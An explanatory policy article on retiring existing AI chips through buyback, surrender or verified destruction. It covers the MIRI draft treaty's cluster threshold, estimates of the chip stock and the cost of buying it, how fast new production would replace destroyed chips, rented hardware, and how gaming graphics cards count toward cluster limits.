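# Buyback, surrender and verified destruction of existing AI chips

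## What would it mean to retire existing AI chips, and who has proposed it?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built mainly for training or running artificial intelligence models, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Retiring such a chip means taking it out of unrestricted use. A government might buy it and scrap it, oblige the owner to hand it over, or move it to a site where inspectors can see what it computes. Retirement applies to chips already in data centres, laboratories and private hands, whereas export controls and production limits apply to chips that haven't yet been sold.

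### Why the existing stock matters

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the data. Almost all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which an accelerator does quickly because it has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the run would take one chip about 160 years and two thousand chips about a month. Developers therefore buy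 accelerators by the thousand and house them in one building with fast links, because the chips have to exchange partial results throughout training.

Because chips differ in speed, a mixed stock is usually counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing rate of one H100 in its SXM (server) version. Scher and colleagues also express it in "total processing performance", the measure used in American export rules, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,840. Many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by length gives them the same score at either length. H100-equivalents leave out memory, which also matters in training, though Scher and colleagues judge it less important than speed.

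An export licence applies when a chip is sold, and the chip then works for years even if the rules change. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and other American firms could sell high-end chips to China in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2025), which opposed the decision, the chip in question, the H200, is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had built to comply with the earlier limits. A later president could reverse the policy and stop further shipments, but the H200s already delivered would keep working.

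Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from existing chips depends on how many go unmonitored, not on their share of the world's computing power. Production is growing so fast that new chips will soon make up most of that power, but two thousand H100s will be able to do the same training run next year as this year. The argument therefore seems right, unless dangerous models always need far more hardware than the old stock could supply. Improvements in software are reducing the hardware needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations required to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two thousand H100s could after two years train what had once taken eighteen thousand.

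### Three choices in any programme

A government can obtain chips for retirement by offering to buy them, asking owners to surrender them voluntarily, or requiring surrender by law. The word "buyback" covers any programme that pays owners, including one that gives them no right to refuse.

The government must also decide what happens to the hardware. Elimination makes a chip permanently unusable through an agreed and observed procedure. Storage keeps it intact but idle. Under consolidation, owners move their chips into declared, monitored facilities and keep using them for permitted work.

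Finally, other governments have to believe that all this happened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of establishing where chips are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if given access, while mechanisms on the chips could report their location remotely but would require more technology. How much certainty is enough is partly a political question, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists among the tradeoffs of any such scheme. Verification is much simpler if the chips are destroyed, because inspectors can confirm that a chip has been shredded in one visit, whereas they would have to monitor a working chip for as long as the agreement lasts and distinguish permitted computation from forbidden.

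| How chips are obtained | What happens to them | How others are convinced | Chief difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, with a right to refuse | Destruction | Observers identify the chips and watch the scrapping | Owners can keep the hardware that matters most |
| Legal duty, with or without payment | Destruction | The same, plus a search for undeclared chips | Useful machines are lost for good |
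| Legal duty to declare and move chips | Monitored use | Registers, inspections, checks on workloads | A state that expels the inspectors still has working chips |
| Purchase or surrender | Storage | Seals and repeated inventories | The owner or the state can put the chips back to work |

### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed proposal in the third row is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI regards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, as a probable cause of human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than developers used for near-frontier models in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP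 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit for further training of models that predate the treaty would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

Inspectors can enforce a rule about training only if they know where the chips are, so the draft turns the thresholds into a limit on hardware. It defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with a total capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines together carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would be a covered cluster, but two would not, because their total is exactly 16. Every covered cluster would have to go into a declared facility open to inspection, while smaller sets could stay where they are.

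Why 16? The reasoning rests on how slowly a small cluster trains. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 15,840 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format), which doubles the peak, but a real training run might use only half of what the chips could do in theory. The doubling and the halving cancel, leaving about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

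- 10²² FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, almost exactly two years.

The owner of the largest permitted unmonitored cluster could thus reach the reporting threshold in a week but would need to run it continuously for two years to reach the prohibited level. The same cluster could reach the 10²³ limit on retraining older models in only 73 days, so the draft relies more on law and detection than on slow hardware to enforce that limit.

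The limit also has to be high enough to exempt ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that individuals rarely own so many. Links of 25 gigabits a second are also faster than internet connections outside data centres. A higher limit would exempt more small firms and universities, but it would make it easier to split a forbidden run across several clusters, each just below the limit. The draft therefore forbids owners from breaking up a covered cluster to escape the rule.

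Scher and colleagues present all these figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise. The limit of sixteen H100-equivalents seems especially likely to become outdated. If software kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years to hold capabilities at the same level. Eventually it would cover home computers. This is a main reason the draft restricts AI research as well as hardware, which is probably its most contentious feature. The draft also lets the head of the coalition's technical body change the cluster limit immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree.

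The draft gives countries 120 days to consolidate their covered clusters, with compensation as a supporting tool. It requires destruction only for chips that leave service, and counts broken chips as working until the coalition certifies that they have been destroyed. Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary scheme because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They keep chips running so that people can go on using existing AI models. They concede that a country bent on breaking the rules could therefore start much sooner than if the world had dismantled both its AI chips and the industry that makes them, in which case rebuilding might take a decade or more. They expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to compensate for this risk, but admit that they may not have struck the best balance.

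### Other proposals

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, preferably through an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would then join. Governments would compensate companies through buyouts. A separate buyback would pay people who hand over "unaccounted for chips", "perhaps with a big mark-up", to reach holders of chips that no authority can trace and that a register of data centres would miss. Krueger thinks the authorities could find most of the hardware easily, because data centres need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide, and that consumers would lose little besides AI itself. The short essay, one of a series of daily posts, sets no price and describes no procedure for proving that chips have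 been destroyed.

The AI Futures Project, known for its forecast *AI 2027*, makes a milder proposal in Plan A, the course of action it recommends in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips and establish "common knowledge of the location of all existing chips". Owners would keep their accelerators, and the plan does not involve buying or scrapping chips on any scale. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspection, and the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that would let either government halt them.

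*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is earlier and more cautious. An appendix sketches how inspectors might check a country's declared stock of AI chips, with special facilities for eliminating them, but Baker labels the scheme "not a policy suggestion". Baker also reviews the history of nuclear verification. The strongest systems have had no known major failure, but an older one, which focused on the sites governments had declared, repeatedly missed secret sites. A chip programme that checked only the hardware people handed in would have the same weakness.

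Many calls for a halt or slowdown don't address existing chips in detail. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues that governments could enforce a ban because so few companies can make advanced chips. The blog Continuations suggests starting with the largest data centres and adapting the nuclear model, in which states declare their sites and inspectors verify the declarations. Both ideas are easier to carry out than collecting chips, but they leave smaller holdings largely unmonitored.

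### The case for and against

The best argument for destroying chips rather than monitoring them is that it would slow a breakout, a sudden return to prohibited activity that succeeds before others can stop it. Anyone attempting one would have to build new machines first. Destruction would also spare inspectors the hard job of judging what a working chip is doing. If governments wait, Krueger expects dangerous AI to become cheap enough that they either drift into mass surveillance or, after some disaster, bomb data centres in a panic. He thinks removing the hardware early would avoid both, but grants that the method becomes less effective each year as chips and chip-making technology spread.

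These benefits depend on stopping production too. Scher and colleagues describe a decade of delay, but they assume that the factories are gone along with the chips. If the factories kept running, new chips would replace the ones a government scrapped.

The case for retiring existing chips depends first on how close superintelligence is. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* relays this point from a January 2026 article by Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who favour strict controls if AI is accelerating towards superintelligence. The case for such controls weakens if progress levels off. Brookings also cites policy analyst James Lewis's finding that badly designed export controls have often hurt the technological lead they were supposed to protect. The argument concerns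 chip sales, but it applies with more force to destruction, because a government can quickly relax an export rule but cannot restore a destroyed chip that would otherwise have done useful scientific or commercial work.

Other critics object to the policing. When the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several called its chip rules a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and are inspected while most people notice nothing. An H100 costs around $40,000, so no ordinary laptop contains one. Ordinary devices could not easily replace H100s either. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and the largest successful decentralised run so far has reached about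 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

That reply is persuasive for factories and big data centres, but less so for a programme that has to find every cluster worth half a million dollars. To find these clusters, Scher and colleagues would combine police and intelligence work with mandatory reporting, power monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They accept that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that an unchecked race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

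The search could miss hidden chips, and the deeper the agreed cut, the more a small error in counting matters. Suppose two countries agree to destroy 90 percent of their chips, and one hides 5 percent of its stock from the count. If it destroys 90 percent of the rest, it keeps 14.5 percent of its original stock instead of 10 percent, which is 45 percent more than the agreement allows. The hidden chips also become more valuable once the other country has destroyed its own. Hidden chips are less of a problem if countries monitor how chips are used instead of destroying them, because honest countries still have working machines to respond with.

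None of these proposals comes from a government, and their proponents do not expect quick adoption. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Astral Codex Ten notes that even in the Plan A scenario, the idea stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. American policy in 2026 has dealt with chip sales. Rules from January require chipmakers to check who their customers are and how well they guard the hardware, and to have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance. The Commerce Department also considered tying export licences to the amount of computing power a company wanted to acquire, but dropped the proposal before formally issuing it, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The January rules do not require companies to give up chips they bought earlier, or offer to pay them for doing so.

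## How many chips are there, and what would it cost to buy them?

A government planning a buyback would first have to work out how many chips it was offering to buy. Chip companies rarely publish sales by model, so outsiders have to estimate them. The fullest public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware quarter by quarter.

### The stock

The method depends on what each maker discloses. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI processors, splits it among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each part by an average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company's shipments outside China had reached 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips (mainly the B200 and B300). Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million,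 slightly above his Hopper figure and about 15 percent below his Blackwell figure.

Other makers disclose less. The figures for Google come from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs. For Amazon's Trainium2, Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimated the size of two data centres from satellite data and Amazon's statements, and reasoned that these held about half of all Trainium2 chips (*AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most estimates a 90 percent range of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and treats the Amazon figures as the weakest.

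By the end of 2025, makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual increase at 2.6 times, and a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so a 2.6-fold increase implies about 33 million by mid-2026.

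Thirty-three million is a rough figure. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites another Epoch estimate, that about 60 very large sites hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed total. That would make the total about 44 million, but some of the 60 sites are still under construction, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Epoch estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, because installation takes one or two quarters. The rest were in warehouses, in transit or waiting for power, so an inspector who visited only working data centres would miss them. Epoch doesn't subtract scrapped chips, though few are old enough to have been scrapped, and it leaves out gaming cards.

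The quarterly data run in full to September 2025. Added up by maker, with Epoch's average purchase prices, they give this picture:

| Maker | H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 | Share | Average price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 million | 64% | $21,500 |
| Google | 2.8 million | 17% | $7,200 |
| Amazon | 1.5 million | 9% | $5,900 (Trainium2 only) |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% | $9,800 |
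| Huawei | 0.6 million | 3% | $31,700 |

Buyers paid about $285 billion for all of this, or roughly $17,000 per H100-equivalent, not counting servers and buildings. Old chips provide very little of the total computing power. Epoch counts about a million A100s and A800s (the A800 is the version of the A100 made for China) sold since 2022, but they equal only 320,000 H100s, about 1 percent of the mid-2026 stock. All chips sold before July 2024 make up about 11 percent. A programme that collected only hardware its owners were ready to replace would therefore retire many chips but little computing power.

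Epoch counts H100-equivalents by peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which for most chips gives the same ratios as the 16-bit measure. Epoch also has an index of capacity for running trained models, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. On that index, the Russian report says, a GB300 (a B300 packaged with Nvidia's own central processor) equals eight H200s. Blackwell chips supply about 73 percent of the world's capacity on the index, compared with half of the world's total peak speed. The index is theoretical, and in a test with one large model the GB300 reached about half the predicted rate.

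### Who owns it

Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, or about a million H100-equivalents. This excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024, which would add at most about half a percentage point. All these shares are based on the owner's nationality rather than the chips' location, so an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American.

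The chips are much more scattered than their ownership. If Liang's percentage is right, inspecting the world's 60 largest sites would cover little more than a quarter of the stock, while orders to five companies would cover 71 percent.

The remaining 24 percent or so of the world's stock belongs neither to the five companies nor to Chinese owners. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at two sites in Memphis at the end of 2025, and specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave also have large fleets. The rest belongs to smaller clouds, ordinary firms, universities and governments, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Outsiders can't tell how much is in clusters of 20 or 200 chips. It could be a few percent of the world's stock or more than ten.

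Even one percent of the 33 million H100-equivalents is 330,000, enough to build 165 clusters of 2,000 H100s. Each cluster could repeat the gpt-oss-120B training run in weeks.

### Three ways to set a price

Scher and colleagues put the cost of sixteen H100s at $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, 10 million would cost about $312 billion and 33 million just over $1 trillion. But $31,250 is close to what small buyers pay for an H100 in a complete server, which Epoch found listed at around $35,000 per chip. Large customers pay less, and newer chips do the same work for less money.

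Replacement cost is what an owner would have to spend to get the same computing power back. Epoch's average prices for new chips are $12,000 for an A100, $25,000 for an H100, $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for a B300. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so replacing chips with B300s would cost $17,000 per H100-equivalent, or about $560 billion for the whole stock. Buying complete racks of 72 chips would cost $16,500 to $22,000 per H100-equivalent, based on HSBC's estimate of $3 million per rack and the up to $4 million that Apple reportedly paid.

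Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay far less for the same computing power than Nvidia's customers do, even though Google's price includes a profit for Broadcom. A Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000. If a government paid Amazon that amount for each chip, and Amazon had to buy Nvidia chips instead, the money would replace only about a third of the lost computing power.

Second-hand value should be lower than replacement cost, since used hardware has less life left. Epoch's prices cover only new chips, so the value of used ones has to be inferred. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch's finding that performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. If used chips lose value at the matching rate, roughly a third each year, an H100 that cost $25,000 in 2024 would sell for about $11,000 in 2026. An A100 should sell for no more than $5,400, the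 price of equal speed in new B300s. Both figures could be too low in a shortage, when buyers may pay extra for chips available immediately.

The third basis is the income an owner gives up. Press reports put OpenAI's spending on rented computing at $16 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's capacity grew that year from 386,000 to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At a steady growth rate, the average would have been around 900,000, so OpenAI paid about $17,800 a year per H100-equivalent, or $2 an hour. Rental prices across the industry rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which would bring the yearly figure to $23,000. Over three more years of use, an owner would collect $69,000 at that rate, or $49,000 if rents fell by a third each year as better chips arrived. Some of that money pays for electricity, buildings and staff,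 so the lost profit is smaller. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the supply of computing, so rents may not fall soon.

No one knows how much of the stock is in small clusters, so the last column of this table simply assumes 5 percent, or 1.65 million H100-equivalents:

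| Basis | Per H100-equivalent | Whole stock | Small clusters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' 2025 price | $31,250 | $1.03 trillion | $52 billion |
| Replacement with new B300s | $17,000 | $560 billion | $28 billion |
| Second-hand value of a 2024 H100 | $11,000 | $360 billion | $18 billion |
| Three years' rent, before costs | $49,000–$69,000 | $1.6–2.3 trillion | $81–114 billion |

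The second-hand row understates the value of the whole stock, because half of it is Blackwell chips no more than two years old. The row is a better estimate for small clusters if they contain more old hardware, but their owners also paid the highest prices per chip and may expect to recover what they paid.

The right basis for compensation depends on whether owners are allowed to buy new chips afterwards. If they are, $17,000 plus compensation for the interruption covers their loss. If the same agreement stops production, they cannot restore their business at any price, and their lost income is a better measure of the harm. The payment required by law may differ, and a government that compels surrender need not pay what a willing seller would ask. Still, a buyback could cost several times as much if it accompanies a production halt.

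These sums are large but not impossible. Epoch expects companies to be spending on AI chips and data centres at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, so buying the whole stock at replacement cost would take about seven months of that spending. Buying only the chips in small clusters would take less than two weeks of it. The chips that governments would struggle to find therefore account for little of the total cost, most of which is for chips they could locate through five companies.

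Delaying a buyback would make it more expensive. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year while the price of computing power falls by a third, the cost of buying everything rises by about 75 percent a year. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that on Epoch's numbers, the world is on course to go from about 20 million AI chips in 2026 to 200 million by the end of 2028.

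### How quickly would new chips replace the old?

Fast growth also limits what a purchase achieves. Suppose a stock S would grow by a factor of g each year if left alone, and a government destroys a share f of it once but leaves the factories running.

- After t years without the programme, the stock would be S × gᵗ. The factories would have added S × (gᵗ − 1).
- The programme leaves S × (1 − f). With the same additions, the stock after t years is S × (gᵗ − f).
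- This equals the original S when gᵗ = 1 + f, so the time to recover is t = ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(g).

| Share destroyed | Recovery if the stock doubles each year | Recovery at 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months | 5.1 months |
| 90% | 11.1 months | 8.1 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 8.7 months |

The result doesn't depend much on which recent growth rate one uses. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, if all existing chips were destroyed, new sales would restore the lost capacity in nine months. At Epoch's longer-term rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, this would take seven months. Capacity for running models has grown faster still, at 4.6 times a year, and would recover in five and a half months.

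The effect of the programme keeps shrinking even after the stock of chips recovers to its old level, because the programme removes a fixed quantity of chips while the quantity that would have existed keeps multiplying. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, two years after the destruction of every AI chip on Earth, the world would have 85 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, putting it about two months behind schedule. That is a poor return on half a trillion dollars or more, unless the government needs those particular months, for instance to negotiate a limit on production.

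Destroying chips would reduce the stock for longer if governments also limited production, and permanently if they ended it. Chipmakers added about 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. If governments froze output at that rate, factories would need about ten months to replace half the stock and twenty to replace all of it. At a tenth of that rate, they would need about eight years to replace half and sixteen to replace all of it.

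If chip production stopped, the existing stock would shrink even without a buyback. Epoch puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. Most of the 2026 stock is less than two years old, so a halt on its own would leave much of it working until about 2030, and careful owners could probably keep it running longer. Adding a buyback to a halt would retire the chips several years earlier, but a buyback without a halt would gain only months.

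Recovery would be faster still if owners spent their compensation on new chips. A company that received $25,000 for a 2024 H100 could buy nearly one and a half times as much computing power in B300s. Factories already have trouble meeting demand, so at first the extra orders would mostly lengthen the queue and raise prices. In time, higher prices would pay for more production. If the orders raised output by a share b throughout the recovery, the condition would become gᵗ = 1 + f ÷ (1 + b). With output up by a quarter and growth of 2.6 times a year, recovery from the loss of half the stock would take 4.2 months instead of 5.1. Governments could forbid owners to spend the payment on chips, but this would do little if others could still buy them.

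### Rented chips

The companies that most need AI chips often rent them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all rented from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A buyback that paid chip owners would pay these cloud companies. OpenAI would lose its computing capacity and get nothing from the programme, unless its contracts entitled it to a refund or the government paid renters separately.

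Annual rent can also far exceed the value of the hardware. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. At $17,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips in Colossus 1 would cost $5.1 billion to replace. Epoch suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium, and the size of its share of Colossus 2 is unclear, but no owner with such a tenant would voluntarily sell the chips at replacement cost.

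Ending a rental contract does not by itself take chips out of use. A cloud provider keeps the chips in its own building and can cut off a customer when the contract ends, or earlier if its terms allow, but the chips can then serve another customer. Under an equipment lease, the customer has the hardware and the lessor keeps legal title. The lessor can normally demand the chips back at the end of the term, and a government could pay it to scrap them instead of leasing them again. By then the chips would be several years old and cheaper to buy.

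Nvidia sold most of its chips, and a seller has no right to take back what it sold unless the sales contract gives it one. If Nvidia had leased them all, it could have recalled them as the leases expired. Even its own cloud division, according to Epoch, mostly uses hardware that Nvidia sold to other companies and then rented back. A government could require chipmakers to lease future chips under contracts that allow recall by government order. Each chip would then have a known holder and a return date, but the terms would cover existing chips only if their owners agreed to them or a law imposed them. Where owners have pledged chips as security for loans, the lender will also usually want repayment before it allows the chips to be destroyed.

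## Must gaming graphics cards be included?

The stock of 33 million H100-equivalents leaves out gaming graphics cards. These circuit boards plug into ordinary PCs to draw the images in games, but they can also train AI models because, like AI chips, they do many simple calculations in parallel. Recent Nvidia gaming cards contain Tensor Cores, circuits that, as Nvidia explains, multiply small tables of numbers in a single instruction. A programme that had to collect gaming cards would deal with millions of private owners as well as the companies that run data centres.

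### How gaming cards compare with data-centre chips

The RTX 4090 (2022) and the RTX 5090 (2025) are the fastest gaming cards of their generations. This table compares the figures in Nvidia's 2025 paper on the RTX 5090 with the company's specifications for two data-centre chips. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 (SXM) | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
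| 16-bit operations a second | 165 trillion | 210 trillion | 990 trillion | about 2,500 trillion |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link to other chips | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W | 1,400 W |

Advertised speeds are much higher than the speeds that matter for training. For the RTX 5090, the relevant speed is one sixteenth of the 3,352 trillion operations a second that Nvidia advertises, a figure that assumes 4-bit numbers and a trick for skipping multiplications by zero.

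Six RTX 4090s match one H100 in arithmetic performance. At their launch price of $1,599 each, they cost about $9,600, compared with $17,000 for the same performance from new B300s. Shortages have often pushed gaming cards well above their launch prices, but even at $3,000 each, RTX 5090s provide the equivalent of an H100 for $14,200. Developers still pay more for data-centre chips, mainly because of their memory and the links between them.

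Training a model takes much more memory than storing it. A common method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, to hold the parameter, a more precise copy of it, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. A model with 8.6 billion parameters needs about 138 GB, which takes two H100s or six RTX 4090s. A model with 72 billion needs about 1,150 GB, which takes 15 H100s or 48 RTX 4090s, before counting working space.

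Ninety-six RTX 4090s have 2,304 GB of memory between them, nearly twice as much as 16 H100s. But each card has only 24 GB, so the owner has to split a large model among many cards and depends on the links between them. Gaming cards communicate over PCI Express, the general-purpose connection inside a PC, at a seventh to a fourteenth of the speed of an H100's own link.

Links between chips get much slower with distance. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server, tens of gigabytes a second between servers in a data centre, and hundreds of megabits a second over the internet. In the simplest form of shared training, every machine has to send about twice as much data as the model's corrections contain after each step. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 34 GB. Sending it over a 200-megabit-per-second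 connection would take 23 minutes, whereas a whole training step in a data centre can take less than a second.

### Forty-eight cards or ninety-six?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already covers gaming cards if enough of them are together. Its definition of AI chips allows for hardware that was built for other purposes but works well for AI. The number of gaming cards that make up the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents depends on how one measures them.

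The draft measures H100-equivalents either by 16-bit speed or by total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure. The full formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second without skipping zeros. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations. For an H100, this gives 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the two measures agree.

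TPP overstates how fast gaming cards can train AI models compared with an H100, because of how the cards add numbers. Multiplying two tables of numbers means adding up long series of products, and a chip can keep the running total in 16 bits or in 32. Developers normally train with 32-bit totals, because rounding errors build up in shorter ones. An H100 is equally fast either way, but an RTX 4090 performs 330 trillion operations a second with 16-bit totals and only 165 trillion with 32-bit ones. TPP uses the higher rate, so the card scores 330.3 × 16 = 5,285, a third of an H100's score, although it has only a sixth of an H100's training speed.

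| Measure | RTX 4090s needed to exceed 16 H100s | RTX 5090s needed to exceed 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals | 96 | 76 |
| TPP | 48 | 38 |
| Memory bandwidth | 54 | 30 |

Memory bandwidth matters most for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it produces text.

The draft adds up the TPP of each chip, so 48 RTX 4090s would form a covered cluster. TPP overstates their training performance, but it is probably the better measure for a law, because exporters already use it and it doesn't depend on how the owner programs the card. Training speed is also harder to establish. Nvidia's 2023 paper on the RTX 4090 lists 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second with 32-bit totals, while its 2025 paper gives 330 trillion for the same card.

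The draft also treats chips in the same place as one cluster, whoever owns them. Under a literal reading, 48 neighbours with RTX 4090s in a block of flats would have to move their cards to a monitored facility, as would a gaming café with 40 RTX 5090s. Negotiators could exclude the neighbours by counting cards together only if they have the same owner or work together on a task, but the café would still need an exemption.

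### How many cards are there?

Outsiders also have to estimate how many RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s there are. In 2025, around 1 percent of the PCs in Valve's monthly survey of users of Steam, its online game shop, had an RTX 4090. Steam had about 132 million monthly users in 2021, the last year for which Valve gave a figure, and 1 percent of those users would have 1.3 million cards. The survey misses most cards in workstations and servers, and RTX 5090s have been on sale since early 2025, so two to five million is a plausible range for the two models together. Five million would be about 4 percent of the desktop graphics cards sold since the RTX 4090 came out, if sales run at roughly 35 million a year.

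Two to five million cards would add 0.3 to 1 million H100-equivalents by training speed, or 1 to 3 percent of the AI chip stock. Measured by TPP, the share would be twice as large. Even if the estimate is badly wrong, high-end gaming cards are a small part of the world's computing power, because it would take 20 million RTX 4090s to increase the stock by a tenth.

Cheaper cards add up to more computing power. An RTX 4070 does 58 trillion operations a second with 32-bit accumulation and has 12 GB of memory. A hundred million cards like it, about three years' sales, would match the computing power of 5.9 million H100s, or 18 percent of the AI chip stock. This estimate is generous because many of the cards people buy are slower.

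### Can gaming cards do the work of data-centre chips?

Some owners already use gaming cards in AI servers. In October 2023 the United States tightened its export controls on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which covered the RTX 4090. The trade press soon reported that Chinese workshops were moving the processors and memory from RTX 4090s to new boards with slimmer coolers, so that several would fit in one server. Later conversions doubled the memory to 48 GB. The number of cards converted is unknown.

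The conversion works because Nvidia uses the same processor designs in its professional products. Its L40 data-centre card has the same AD102 processor as the RTX 4090, with 48 GB of memory. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the RTX PRO 6000, with 96 GB, has the same processor as the RTX 5090. Extra memory lets an owner train a larger model on each card, but the converted cards still have to communicate over PCI Express.

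The other way to use gaming cards is to leave them in people's homes and connect them over the internet. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that academics, startups and large corporations have all proposed training on scattered machines. The table lists three published runs that used very different hardware, with the computation in each estimated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

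| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards, and a few machines run by the organisers | 2.6 × 10²² |

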